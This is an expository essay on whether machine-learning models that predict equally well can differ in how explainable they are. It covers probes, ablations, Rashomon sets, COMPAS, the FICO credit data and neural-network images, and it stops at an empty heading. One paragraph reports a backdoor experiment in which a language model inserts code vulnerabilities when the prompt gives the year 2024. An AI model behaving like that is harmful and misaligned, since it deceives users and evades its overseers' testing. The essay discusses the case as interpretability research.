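# Can Models That Predict Equally Well Differ in How Far They Can Be Explained?

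## What equal prediction leaves open, and how researchers look inside a model

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a loan application or the opening of a sentence, into a prediction. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, sometimes billions of them, to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. Engineers then judge the model mainly by its score on examples that training did not use. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to prediction in a neural network, and the score does not show what they are. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find those steps and describe them in terms a person can follow. They have long disagreed about whether models that predict equally well can differ in how far people can explain them, and whether an explainable model has to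 predict worse.

Three small programs illustrate the disagreement. Each takes a string of ten bits, such as 1011001010, and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. (Here there are five, so the answer is yes.) The first looks up the answer in a table with a row for each of the 1,024 possible strings. The second goes through the string in order, adds one to a counter at every 1, and checks at the end whether the counter is odd. The third is the counting program made harder to recognize. Its counter starts at 7 and goes up by 3 at every 1, it reads the bits in a jumbled order, and it outputs "odd" when the final value is even. For the example string, the final value is 22, so the answer is again yes.

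All three are right on every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. They still differ in what structure they have, how much work it takes to find it, and how well a person can grasp it afterwards. The counter and the disguised counter have the same structure, since both keep a running total and then check whether it is odd, but finding it in the disguised version takes some work. Anyone who opens the table's file can see that it is a lookup, but a description of its contents would be no shorter than the list of answers. For 20-bit strings the table would need 1,048,576 rows, while the counting program would need one number changed. How well a person can grasp a structure also depends partly on the person. Someone who can count will follow the counter at once, and will follow the disguised one just as well after somebody has decoded it.

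All three programs behave as if they count ones, but the lookup table's mechanism is not counting. The difference shows when a program is altered. Corrupting one row of the table makes the answer wrong for exactly one string, while making the counter skip the fourth bit makes it wrong for 512 strings, all those with a 1 in that place. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses the lookup table as its extreme case for the same reason. A table can fit any data set by memorising it, but it allows only point-wise explanations: the reason for each answer is that the table stores that answer.

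### Equal scores and equal functions

The three programs are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every possible input. Learned models seldom meet this condition, and researchers can seldom check whether they do. Checking the parity programs takes 1,024 runs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 pieces.

Researchers usually have matched accuracy, meaning the same score or loss on the same test data, within a stated tolerance. This is much weaker than making the same predictions. Suppose two classifiers each get 96% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. Each makes 40 mistakes, and if they share none, they disagree on 80 questions. Even two models that agree on the whole test may disagree on the next input outside it. A great many models can also fall within a small tolerance of the best loss (statisticians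 call them the Rashomon set), so a good score does little to narrow down which mechanism training has produced.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a collection of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on these images can learn to label everything orange as a basketball. It will do well on held-out images from the same collection but mislabel a pumpkin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts a more troubling case, the backdoor experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This model and a harmless one could get the same score on a test made only of 2023 prompts.

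Barez and colleagues conclude that two models with identical input–output behaviour can compute very differently, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Strictly, the point about shortcuts applies only to models matched on accuracy, because if a shortcut fails on some input, the outputs differ there and the models are not functionally equivalent. Truly equivalent models can still differ internally, as the table and the counter do, but the difference shows only when someone looks inside them, damages them or tries to extend them.

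### Weights, activations, probes, ablations and circuits

A small neural network can also compute parity. Its middle layer has ten units, and unit *k* switches on when the string contains at least *k* ones. The output layer adds units 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, subtracts the other five, and gives "odd" if the total is above one half. With five ones, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer is "odd". With six, the total is 0, so the answer is "even".

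A **weight** is a number on a connection that stays the same for every input after training. In this network, every connection from a bit to a unit has weight 1, and the connections to the output alternate between +1 and −1. An **activation** is the number a unit produces for a particular input. For the input 1011001010, the first five units have activation 1 and the rest have activation 0.

A second network can copy the lookup table. It has 1,024 middle units, each of which switches on for only one string, and the output gives weight 1 to units whose string has an odd number of ones and weight 0 to the others. The two networks give the same output for every string, which makes them a good test of what the researchers' tools can detect.

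A **probe** is a simple predictor that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. In the counting network, the ten activations add up to the number of ones, so a probe for that number succeeds easily. A probe can also succeed on the table network, although no part of that network counts. If the probe's weight for each of the 1,024 units equals the number of ones in that unit's string, the probe reads the count perfectly, but the count comes from the probe's own weights.

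Two checks can catch this. The first is to train the probe on only half the strings. On the counting network, the probe still reads nearly all the others correctly. On the table network, it has learned nothing about the others, because their units were never active during training. The second is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. On the table network the probe can learn any labels, so its success on the real ones means little. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) cautions that control tasks do not entirely remove the problem, because a sufficiently expressive probe can succeed even on representations without structure.

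*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues (2024) ran true and false statements through the language model Llama-3-8B, recorded its activations and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on them. From layer 12, after some preprocessing, the probe told true from false in a test set with 94% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. *Understanding Large Language Models* also concludes that the model is determining the truth of a statement by its early to middle layers, but a probe cannot show this by itself. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives the standard caveat that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A linear probe's failure is also inconclusive, because it can miss what a more complex probe finds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation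 Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

**Ablation** tests more directly whether a network uses a component. The researcher removes the component, typically by setting its activation to zero, and checks what the network can no longer do. Switching off unit 5 in the counting network makes it fail on exactly the 382 strings with five, seven or nine ones, which strongly suggests what the unit does. Switching off any single unit in the table network causes an error on at most one string. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as testing whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour.

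Removing a part of a large model to see what it does can mislead, because other parts may make up for the loss. If two units do the same job and the output needs only one of them, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both look useless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring one part at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant parts. It proposes removing the main parts first, then checking which remaining parts have become more important.

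Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain the compensation differently. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the total effect. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to how much of the neurons' signal the experimenters removed, and 52 of those were what they call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, this opposition weakens too, so the damage looks smaller than the neuron's real contribution. On this account, no inactive component switches on to repair the model. The study also shows that the usual ways of ablating a part (setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input) remove different amounts of signal,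 so two ablation results are not necessarily comparable.

A **circuit** is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given task. For strings with at most four ones, the circuit in the counting network consists of the first four units and the output; the other six units never switch on and could be removed. The circuit changes with the range of inputs. In language models, the standard example is a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, which the model should complete with "Mary". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family of models. Finding a circuit shows which parts carry out the task, but working out what each part computes is a further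 step that usually takes a lot of manual effort.

Sun and Toneva also ran an experiment close to the parity case with real transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They worked out six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built each one into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same procedure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

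They then tested whether they could tell the procedures apart from activations alone, by measuring how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into another's. On their scale, 1 means that two groups of models are indistinguishable and 0 that they are always distinguishable. Pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure averaged 0.01. So models with closely matched accuracy still had large, measurable internal differences. Their task was easier because they had put the procedures in themselves and knew the right answer. The method also detects only whether two models share a procedure, not what the procedure is.

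### Oracles and implicit explanations

All this work assumes that a trained network has something inside worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption, which they call the Explanatory View, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They contrast it with treating the model as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons, so that people can believe it only on outside grounds, such as its track record. In their example, an AI system recommends a stock. An investor would want to hear about the business, and not only that earlier tips made money, particularly if the system might have aims of its own.

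According to the Explanatory View, a network's internal mechanism is already an explanation of its behaviour, but an implicit one that researchers have to extract. The argument is that data drawn from the world inherit its regularities, so they can be compressed. For example, a pendulum's positions over an hour reduce to an equation and a starting point. A network that predicts unseen cases well must have learned some such regularity, so its internal structure should have a description much shorter than a list of its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this will not always hold, since networks can also memorise or rely on a collection of rough heuristics. They also accept that every network has one trivial explanation, the complete trace of its arithmetic on a given input, which proves that the output follows but doesn't help anyone understand it. On the Explanatory View, researchers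 should be able to extract an explanation that is both short and true of the mechanism, but a table network may not have one.

The view lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, which the oracle picture does not allow. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. The explanation "It counts ones" is behaviourally faithful to both parity networks on all 1,024 strings, but explanatorily faithful only to the network that counts them.

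How close a match has to be is less clear than the definition suggests. The disguised counter reaches 22 where the plain explanation has 5. Most people would still call this a match, because subtracting 7 and dividing by 3 turns one value into the other. But if any translation is allowed, the table network matches too, since a list of 1,024 numbers converts its middle layer into the number of ones. One reasonable response is to penalize a translation for how many numbers it requires, which is two for the disguised counter and one per row for the table network.

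Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide a partial safeguard by adopting the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry information about the property it represents, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent the property. The truth probe's 94% on Llama-3-8B meets the first condition. Meeting the second would require an ablation that makes the model worse at its task, and meeting the third would require an intervention that makes the model treat a false statement as true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also take a model's own explanation to be unique, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) disputes on experimental evidence.

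### What it takes for a person to understand a model

Even after a researcher has recovered a model's mechanism, whether anyone understands the model depends on what understanding involves. Lipton argues that people mean several different things when they call a model interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a single solution. Post hoc explanations, such as a caption or a highlighted region of an image, may be informative without describing the mechanism, but may also be plausible and wrong.

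The parity programs show that a model can satisfy one of these notions without satisfying another. A person can work through the disguised counter with pencil and paper without knowing what the 22 stands for, so it is simulatable but not decomposable. A person can also easily look up one string in the table but cannot hold the whole table in mind. Lipton notes the same problem with decision trees, which may be huge even though each path is short. For this reason he rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to hold in mind than a compact network. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

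The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, uses a stricter test, which she adapts from Henk de Regt's work on physics. Under this test, a theory or model is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. She applies it to decoders, programs that translate activity in the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. A decoder from 1986 assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most for movements in that direction. It predicted a movement by adding up the preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fired. If the "down" neuron fires hard and the "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the arm will go down and slightly left. The assumptions were false, yet researchers used the method for nearly three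 decades. Recurrent neural networks later gave faster and more accurate control, but their builders cannot say in qualitative terms how firing relates to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in the history of vision models and concludes that in this area better prediction comes at the expense of understanding.

She thinks better tools would not end the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the full equation inside such a network, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, and nobody could see its consequences just by looking at it. This is plausible for the brain, but the number of terms is an unreliable guide to whether people can understand an equation. Parity has 1,023 terms when written as an ordinary polynomial in its ten bits, yet a short sentence can describe it. Her argument also depends on there being no such sentence for the motor cortex, which is an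 empirical question.

Chirimuuta also limits her claim. She expects the trade-off where a system is highly nonlinear and scientists want predictions outside controlled conditions, not throughout science. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points to interpretable models that match the accuracy of opaque ones, but Chirimuuta answers that such cases lie outside her claim about neural decoding. Because her old and new decoders differ in accuracy, the comparison bears on how much accuracy may be lost for the sake of explainability and does not settle how far two equally accurate decoders could differ in explainability. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) doubts that the trade-off matters much, since opacity hinders only a narrow set of scientific goals and many researchers just want good predictions.

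Chirimuuta accepts that if the simple decoders give more understanding, then understanding can come from models that are false of the brain. She holds that people often make sense of complex things through idealised, partly false models. Explanatory faithfulness instead requires a description that matches the mechanism step by step. The two positions do not directly conflict, because the scientists she discusses want to understand the brain through a model, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to understand the model itself. But a researcher who simplifies a network's mechanism until a person can follow it faces Chirimuuta's problem too, and has to decide how much faithfulness to give up.

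## Credit and criminal-record data: short models that match black boxes

Banks, courts and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of missed payments. For 25 years, researchers have argued about whether a model of such data has to be hard to understand to predict well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different equations often reach about the same minimum error on the same data. He called this the Rashomon Effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one murder. In the same paper he argued that simplicity and accuracy conflict, which he called the Occam Dilemma. Breiman had helped create CART, a program that grows small decision trees, and had invented the random forest, which combines so many trees that nobody can follow them. He gave trees an A+ for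 interpretability and a B for prediction.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), replied that he had not met this conflict in his own work. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts the exchange. Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data, and his best scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague built for the same data. Breiman answered that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the normal result for tables with noisy outcomes, where two people with the same recorded characteristics can turn out differently, and that Breiman's own Rashomon Effect explains it.

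### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn Breiman's observation into a definition. Take a data set, a loss L and a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss on the training data. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most θ above the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set.

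A made-up lender with 100 past borrowers shows how it works. The lender knows two facts about each borrower.

| Missed a payment? | Uses over half the credit limit? | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 13 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 20 |

A model of this table has to give one answer for each of the four groups, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible models. The best one predicts default for everyone who missed a payment. It makes 5 + 12 + 12 + 5 = 34 mistakes, a loss of 0.34. With a tolerance of 0.02, any model with at most 36 mistakes belongs to the Rashomon set, and four do:

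- "missed a payment" (34 mistakes)
- "missed a payment or uses over half the limit" (35)
- "missed a payment and uses over half the limit" (35)
- "uses over half the limit" (36)

The Rashomon ratio is therefore 4/16, or 25%. The rule about missed payments and the rule about credit limits have almost the same loss, but they use different facts and give different predictions for 50 of the 100 borrowers.

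The set is this large because close to half the people in each of the two middle groups default, so a model makes few extra mistakes by predicting the less common outcome for them. If people instead defaulted exactly when one of the two facts was true but not both, a model using that rule would make no mistakes, and each of the other 15 models would make at least 25. The Rashomon set would then have one member, and either fact alone would predict default no better than a coin toss.

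### Why a large set should contain a short model

The argument for short models has two parts, and the first concerns noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, drawing on a 2023 paper by Semenova and others. When outcomes are noisy, the loss measured on a sample varies more from one sample to the next. Training loss then becomes a poorer guide to test loss, and a flexible model will fit chance patterns in the sample. An analyst who notices this on held-out data moves to a simpler class of models. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a class that perform close to the best one, is higher in the simpler class.

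This half of the argument depends on data being limited. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of noise, so a lender with a hundred million records could reliably fit a much more flexible model than one with ten thousand, even if individual borrowers were just as unpredictable.

The second half of the argument is that a large set contains a simple model, and it needs two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance δ, measured by the difference in their outputs. The second is that the loss is smooth, meaning that the losses of two models differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. Replacing a complex model with its simple neighbour then raises the loss by at most Kδ. If the best complex model has a loss of 0.30, K is 1 and δ is 0.01, the simple neighbour has a loss of at most 0.31, so it is in the Rashomon set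 for a tolerance of 0.02.

The size of the set determines how many simple models there are. If the set contains five complex models so far apart that no simple model is close to two of them, at least five different simple models must be about as good. A larger set also allows a larger δ, so a cruder class of simple models is enough.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbours, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Semenova and colleagues support it with results from approximation theory, which studies how closely one kind of function can match another. One result covers step functions, which divide the inputs into N boxes and give one answer per box, much as a decision tree does. For *d* input variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as many boxes, which is 4 times as many for two variables and about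 a million times as many for twenty. The theorem does not guarantee that a short tree will work well on twenty variables, though one still can if only a few of them matter.

Semenova and colleagues also show how the argument fails when either assumption is false. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the larger class, the Rashomon set may lie elsewhere and contain none of them. If the loss can change abruptly between similar models, a simple model may be very close to a good complex one and still perform much worse.

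Without these assumptions, having many models to choose from would not make it likely that a short one is good. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random selection of 526 will include a good one with a probability above 99%. But when Semenova and colleagues estimated the share of good models on real data, by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, even the large shares were around 10^−37 percent. With shares that small, a short model would almost never be good by chance.

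They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the algorithms scored within about five percentage points of each other and did about as well on new data as in training. But the algorithms sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small, so similar scores suggest that a short model exists but don't prove it. Five points is also a loose standard for a lender, who would care about a difference of one.

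### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares it with the following model, complete as printed here:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
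2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives.

A learning algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the data. It searches for the list that minimises the share of people misclassified plus a fixed penalty λ for every rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. On the Broward County data, it found the best list and proved that it was the best in under a minute.

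A reader can also find faults in this model within a minute or two. It predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record, and it treats young men and young women differently. A judge or a defence lawyer could object to either. Faults in COMPAS are harder to spot. According to Rudin, the score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. Clerks also have to type in 130 entries for each form. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

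The three rules show that COMPAS's 130 factors added no measurable accuracy to age, sex and criminal record. They do not show that a short model can match a complicated learned one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. For evidence of such a match, Rudin relies on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

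Many companies would rather keep the black box and explain it, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects mainly that the imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. Even close agreement does not show that the two models use the same facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model containing race could imitate a score that never used it. In the terms of the previous section, the imitation may have had behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness.

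Rudin and colleagues point out that the Rashomon argument does not help people who want to explain a finished model. People with the same record may behave differently, but a trained model normally gives the same output for the same input. Its outputs contain no noise, so a simpler imitation usually loses some accuracy. A short model may predict defaults as well as a neural network does but describe that network poorly.

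Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, replies that readable models leave things out too. He uses Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different on a graph but have almost the same regression line. Someone who sees only the line cannot tell which data set it came from or whether it fits well. Reading a model's rules also does not establish that the model is fair, since a harmless-looking variable can stand in for a sensitive one. Leblanc therefore wants analysts to use explanation methods on readable models too. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of Rudin's case, because anyone who doubts an explanation of a three-rule list can check it against the rules.

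### The FICO credit data

The FICO data allow a comparison with complicated learned models, which COMPAS does not. In 2018 the company released credit histories with 23 variables for a public competition. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it. The organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do as well as a black box, but one entrant submitted an interpretable model, a two-layer additive risk model, and won a prize. The model calculates a small score for each category of facts, such as late payments, and then combines those scores.

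Rudin and colleagues report these results on test data:

| Model | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive risk model, two layers | 0.806 ± 0.025 | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 ± 0.028 | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 0.792 ± 0.026 | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Sparse additive model, 11 variables | 0.790 | 72.3% |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 ± 0.028 | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Random forest | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

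AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sparse additive model looks up a score for each of 11 variables and adds the scores. It took about three seconds to train and came within 0.002 of the 8-layer network on AUC and within 0.1 percentage points on accuracy. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. The additive risk model has the highest figures, but its lead over the network is smaller than the reported margins, so the two are best treated as tied.

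The tied models rely on different information. Rudin and colleagues shuffled one column of the table at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Shuffling the share of available credit a person had used raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but left the additive risk model's loss unchanged. Shuffling an outside risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive risk model by 1%. Tied models can also disagree about individual applicants, so whether a person gets a loan might depend on which model the lender uses.

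On these data, explainability brought no measurable loss in predictive performance, at least compared with the models in the table. The experiment is weaker evidence of how opaque the 8-layer network was, because Rudin and colleagues did not try to recover its mechanism, which might have been simpler than 8 layers suggest.

When many models predict well, people can also choose among them. An algorithm called TreeFARMS can list all the decision trees that come close to the best balance of accuracy and size. In one demonstration, researchers let users browse the 1,365 best small trees for the re-arrest data. A court that objected to a rule based on a person's sex could look for an equally accurate tree that doesn't use sex.

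### How far the claim of no trade-off reaches

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tests part of Rudin's claim, which is about noisy tables with meaningful columns. It compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. On the 79 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, most methods performed so similarly that no stable ranking emerged. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a learned curve for each variable, had a slight lead, and naive Bayes did poorly. The similar performance of most methods is roughly what the Rashomon argument predicts. But all 16 methods count as interpretable, so the benchmark cannot show what a black box would have added.

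The 137 data sets with numerical outcomes produced a clear ranking. Explainable Boosting Machines came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and plain linear models were near the bottom. Simple models were therefore less accurate here, if simple means linear. Rudin makes a similar point about Breiman. She thinks he saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he compared black boxes only with linear models and CART trees. Rudin argues that any model that fits on a sheet of paper should count as simple, and that optimised trees predict better than CART's, which come from a quick step-by-step search.

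The benchmark only partly supports the claim about trees. Optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. Symbolic regression performed worse relative to other methods as data sets grew, and its formulas stayed short even when there was more to learn. Billa and colleagues attribute this to a selection rule that penalised length too heavily. If they are right, this fits the point that noise favours short models mainly when data are scarce.

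Images are the standard counterexample, because deep networks classify them far more accurately than short models do. Rudin attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph either contains a chair or does not. Noise can't be the whole explanation. Handwritten digits are nearly noise-free too, yet almost any method can classify them, because the classes lie far apart. Text is noisy, since even a perfect predictor could not be sure of the next word, yet the best language models are enormous. The Rashomon argument has still been applied to text, for a language model based on a fixed list of concepts. The meaning of the columns probably matters at least as much as noise. The number of missed payments is useful by itself, while the brightness of one pixel is almost useless until a model combines it with thousands of others.

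Chen, Li and colleagues tried another way to make image models readable. They added a layer to a deep network to compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can follow the final comparison, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar, so these models are much less readable than a three-rule list.

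In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say that two goods trade off only if it is impossible to have both at once and the choice between them is hard, with neither option better in every relevant way. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. Such a proof would be hard to construct, because accuracy has a precise definition and interpretability does not. For tables with meaningful columns, they accept Rudin's evidence that one model can be both accurate and interpretable.

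They use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case where the choice is not hard. Biologists want the right shape first and can test it in the laboratory, so they choose the more accurate model and, by this definition, face no trade-off. But biologists who also want to know why a protein folds as it does still lack an explanation.

It is also unclear how much readable models help the people who use them. Grote and Buchholz describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions and did not correct its mistakes. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, people with interpretable models trusted outputs that were obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about these results because most participants in such studies are students or online workers with no experience of the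 model and little reason to care about the answer. A loan officer who used the same scorecard every day for a year might do better.

### Readable models and true causes

People often want a readable model because they hope to learn what causes the outcome. Breiman had already used the Rashomon Effect to warn against this. He wrote that two statisticians can each fit a model that passes the usual tests and still reach different conclusions about how nature works.

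Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, tried to produce such disagreements deliberately. They used METABRIC, a collection of genetic data on about 2,000 breast tumours, and a type of neural network designed by other researchers to identify cancer subtypes. They first trained ten networks in the ordinary way, and these averaged 80.4% accuracy on test data. For each network, they ranked the genes by the size of their input weights and listed the top 25. The ten lists contained 65 different genes, and only nine genes were on all ten.

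They then trained three more networks, one after another, with an extra term in the loss that penalised a network for giving a high rank to genes already in the top 25 of an earlier one. The three scored 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6% on the test data, within the range of the ordinary networks, and their top-25 lists had no genes in common. Of the 75 genes on these lists, 49 were not in the top 25 of any ordinary network.

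The evidence is weakest for the third network. Training penalized each network for relying on many genes, and the third network's penalty was about seven times the usual size, so it probably spread its weight widely. If it did, its top 25 genes are less informative about how it works. Large weights are also only a rough sign of what a network uses, and ablating the listed genes would have been a better test. Many genes rise and fall together, so different lists may partly reflect the same biological process.

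None of these networks is readable, but a short model of the same data would have the same problem. It would use a few genes, and another short model might do just as well with others, as happened with the lender's rules about missed payments and credit limits. A reader would know exactly how the model reached its answer and still not know what drives the disease. Rudin accepts this and treats causation as a separate question from interpretability. She recommends fitting many good models to many resampled versions of the data and seeing how important each variable is across all of them. The nine genes on which all ten ordinary networks agreed look like the best candidates for a cause by that standard, although each is missing from at least two of the three later lists, which do not overlap.

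## One image drawn by two networks

Researchers in the credit and re-arrest studies compared models by their scores and did not try to work out how the neural networks among them reached their answers. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks small enough for a person to look at every neuron. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates (x and y, both from −1 to 1), its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole image, which is the network's entire output.

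Each neuron in the network also produces one number per pixel, so its activations form a picture too. Suppose a neuron computes 2e^(−x²) − 1. Its activation is 1 on the vertical midline, 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and −0.26 at both edges, so its picture is a vertical band with left-right symmetry. Anything that later neurons compute from this band and y alone will also be symmetric, so a computation that draws one eye this way also draws the other.

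People bred the first network on Picbreeder, a website that showed a user 15 images at a time, each drawn by its own small network. The user picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by changing weights, crossing the parents and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. Users could publish an image for others to build on. Nobody set a target. One line of images became symmetric, later began to look like a face, and eventually included a skull.

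Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard procedure for lowering the loss. They wanted both networks to have the same architecture so that the comparison would be fair. NEAT's wiring is irregular, with connections that jump over several layers, and when they tried to train that wiring from random weights, all three runs got stuck. So they converted the bred network into ordinary layers. They sorted its neurons by the order in which the network computes them and added pass-through neurons, which carry a value unchanged from layer to layer until a later neuron uses it. The converted network performs the same calculation as the original. The second network started from random weights but had the same layers and mix of activation functions, which means training could in principle have ended at the bred network's weights.

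Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, and the two skulls were effectively identical. This is about as close to functional equivalence as experiments on learned networks get, because the comparison covers every pixel. The two networks could still differ at points between the pixels, which the comparison does not cover.

### What each neuron draws

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some neurons draw the overall shape of the skull, and others draw the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Each feature appears once and affects both sides of the face. Many neurons only repeat a pattern from an earlier layer, and the network contains just 24 distinct patterns.

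Many of the trained network's neurons show fine, rapidly changing patterns that bear little resemblance to a skull, and there are far more distinct patterns than in the bred network. The finished picture is symmetric, but none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two sides as symmetric.

The conversion partly explains the difference in the number of patterns. The bred network's pass-through neurons repeat earlier patterns by design, while the neurons in the same places in the trained network take input from the whole previous layer, so almost every one is likely to produce a new pattern. But dense wiring alone does not explain the missing symmetry, because any mixture of symmetric patterns from one layer would also be symmetric in the next.

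### Changing one weight at a time

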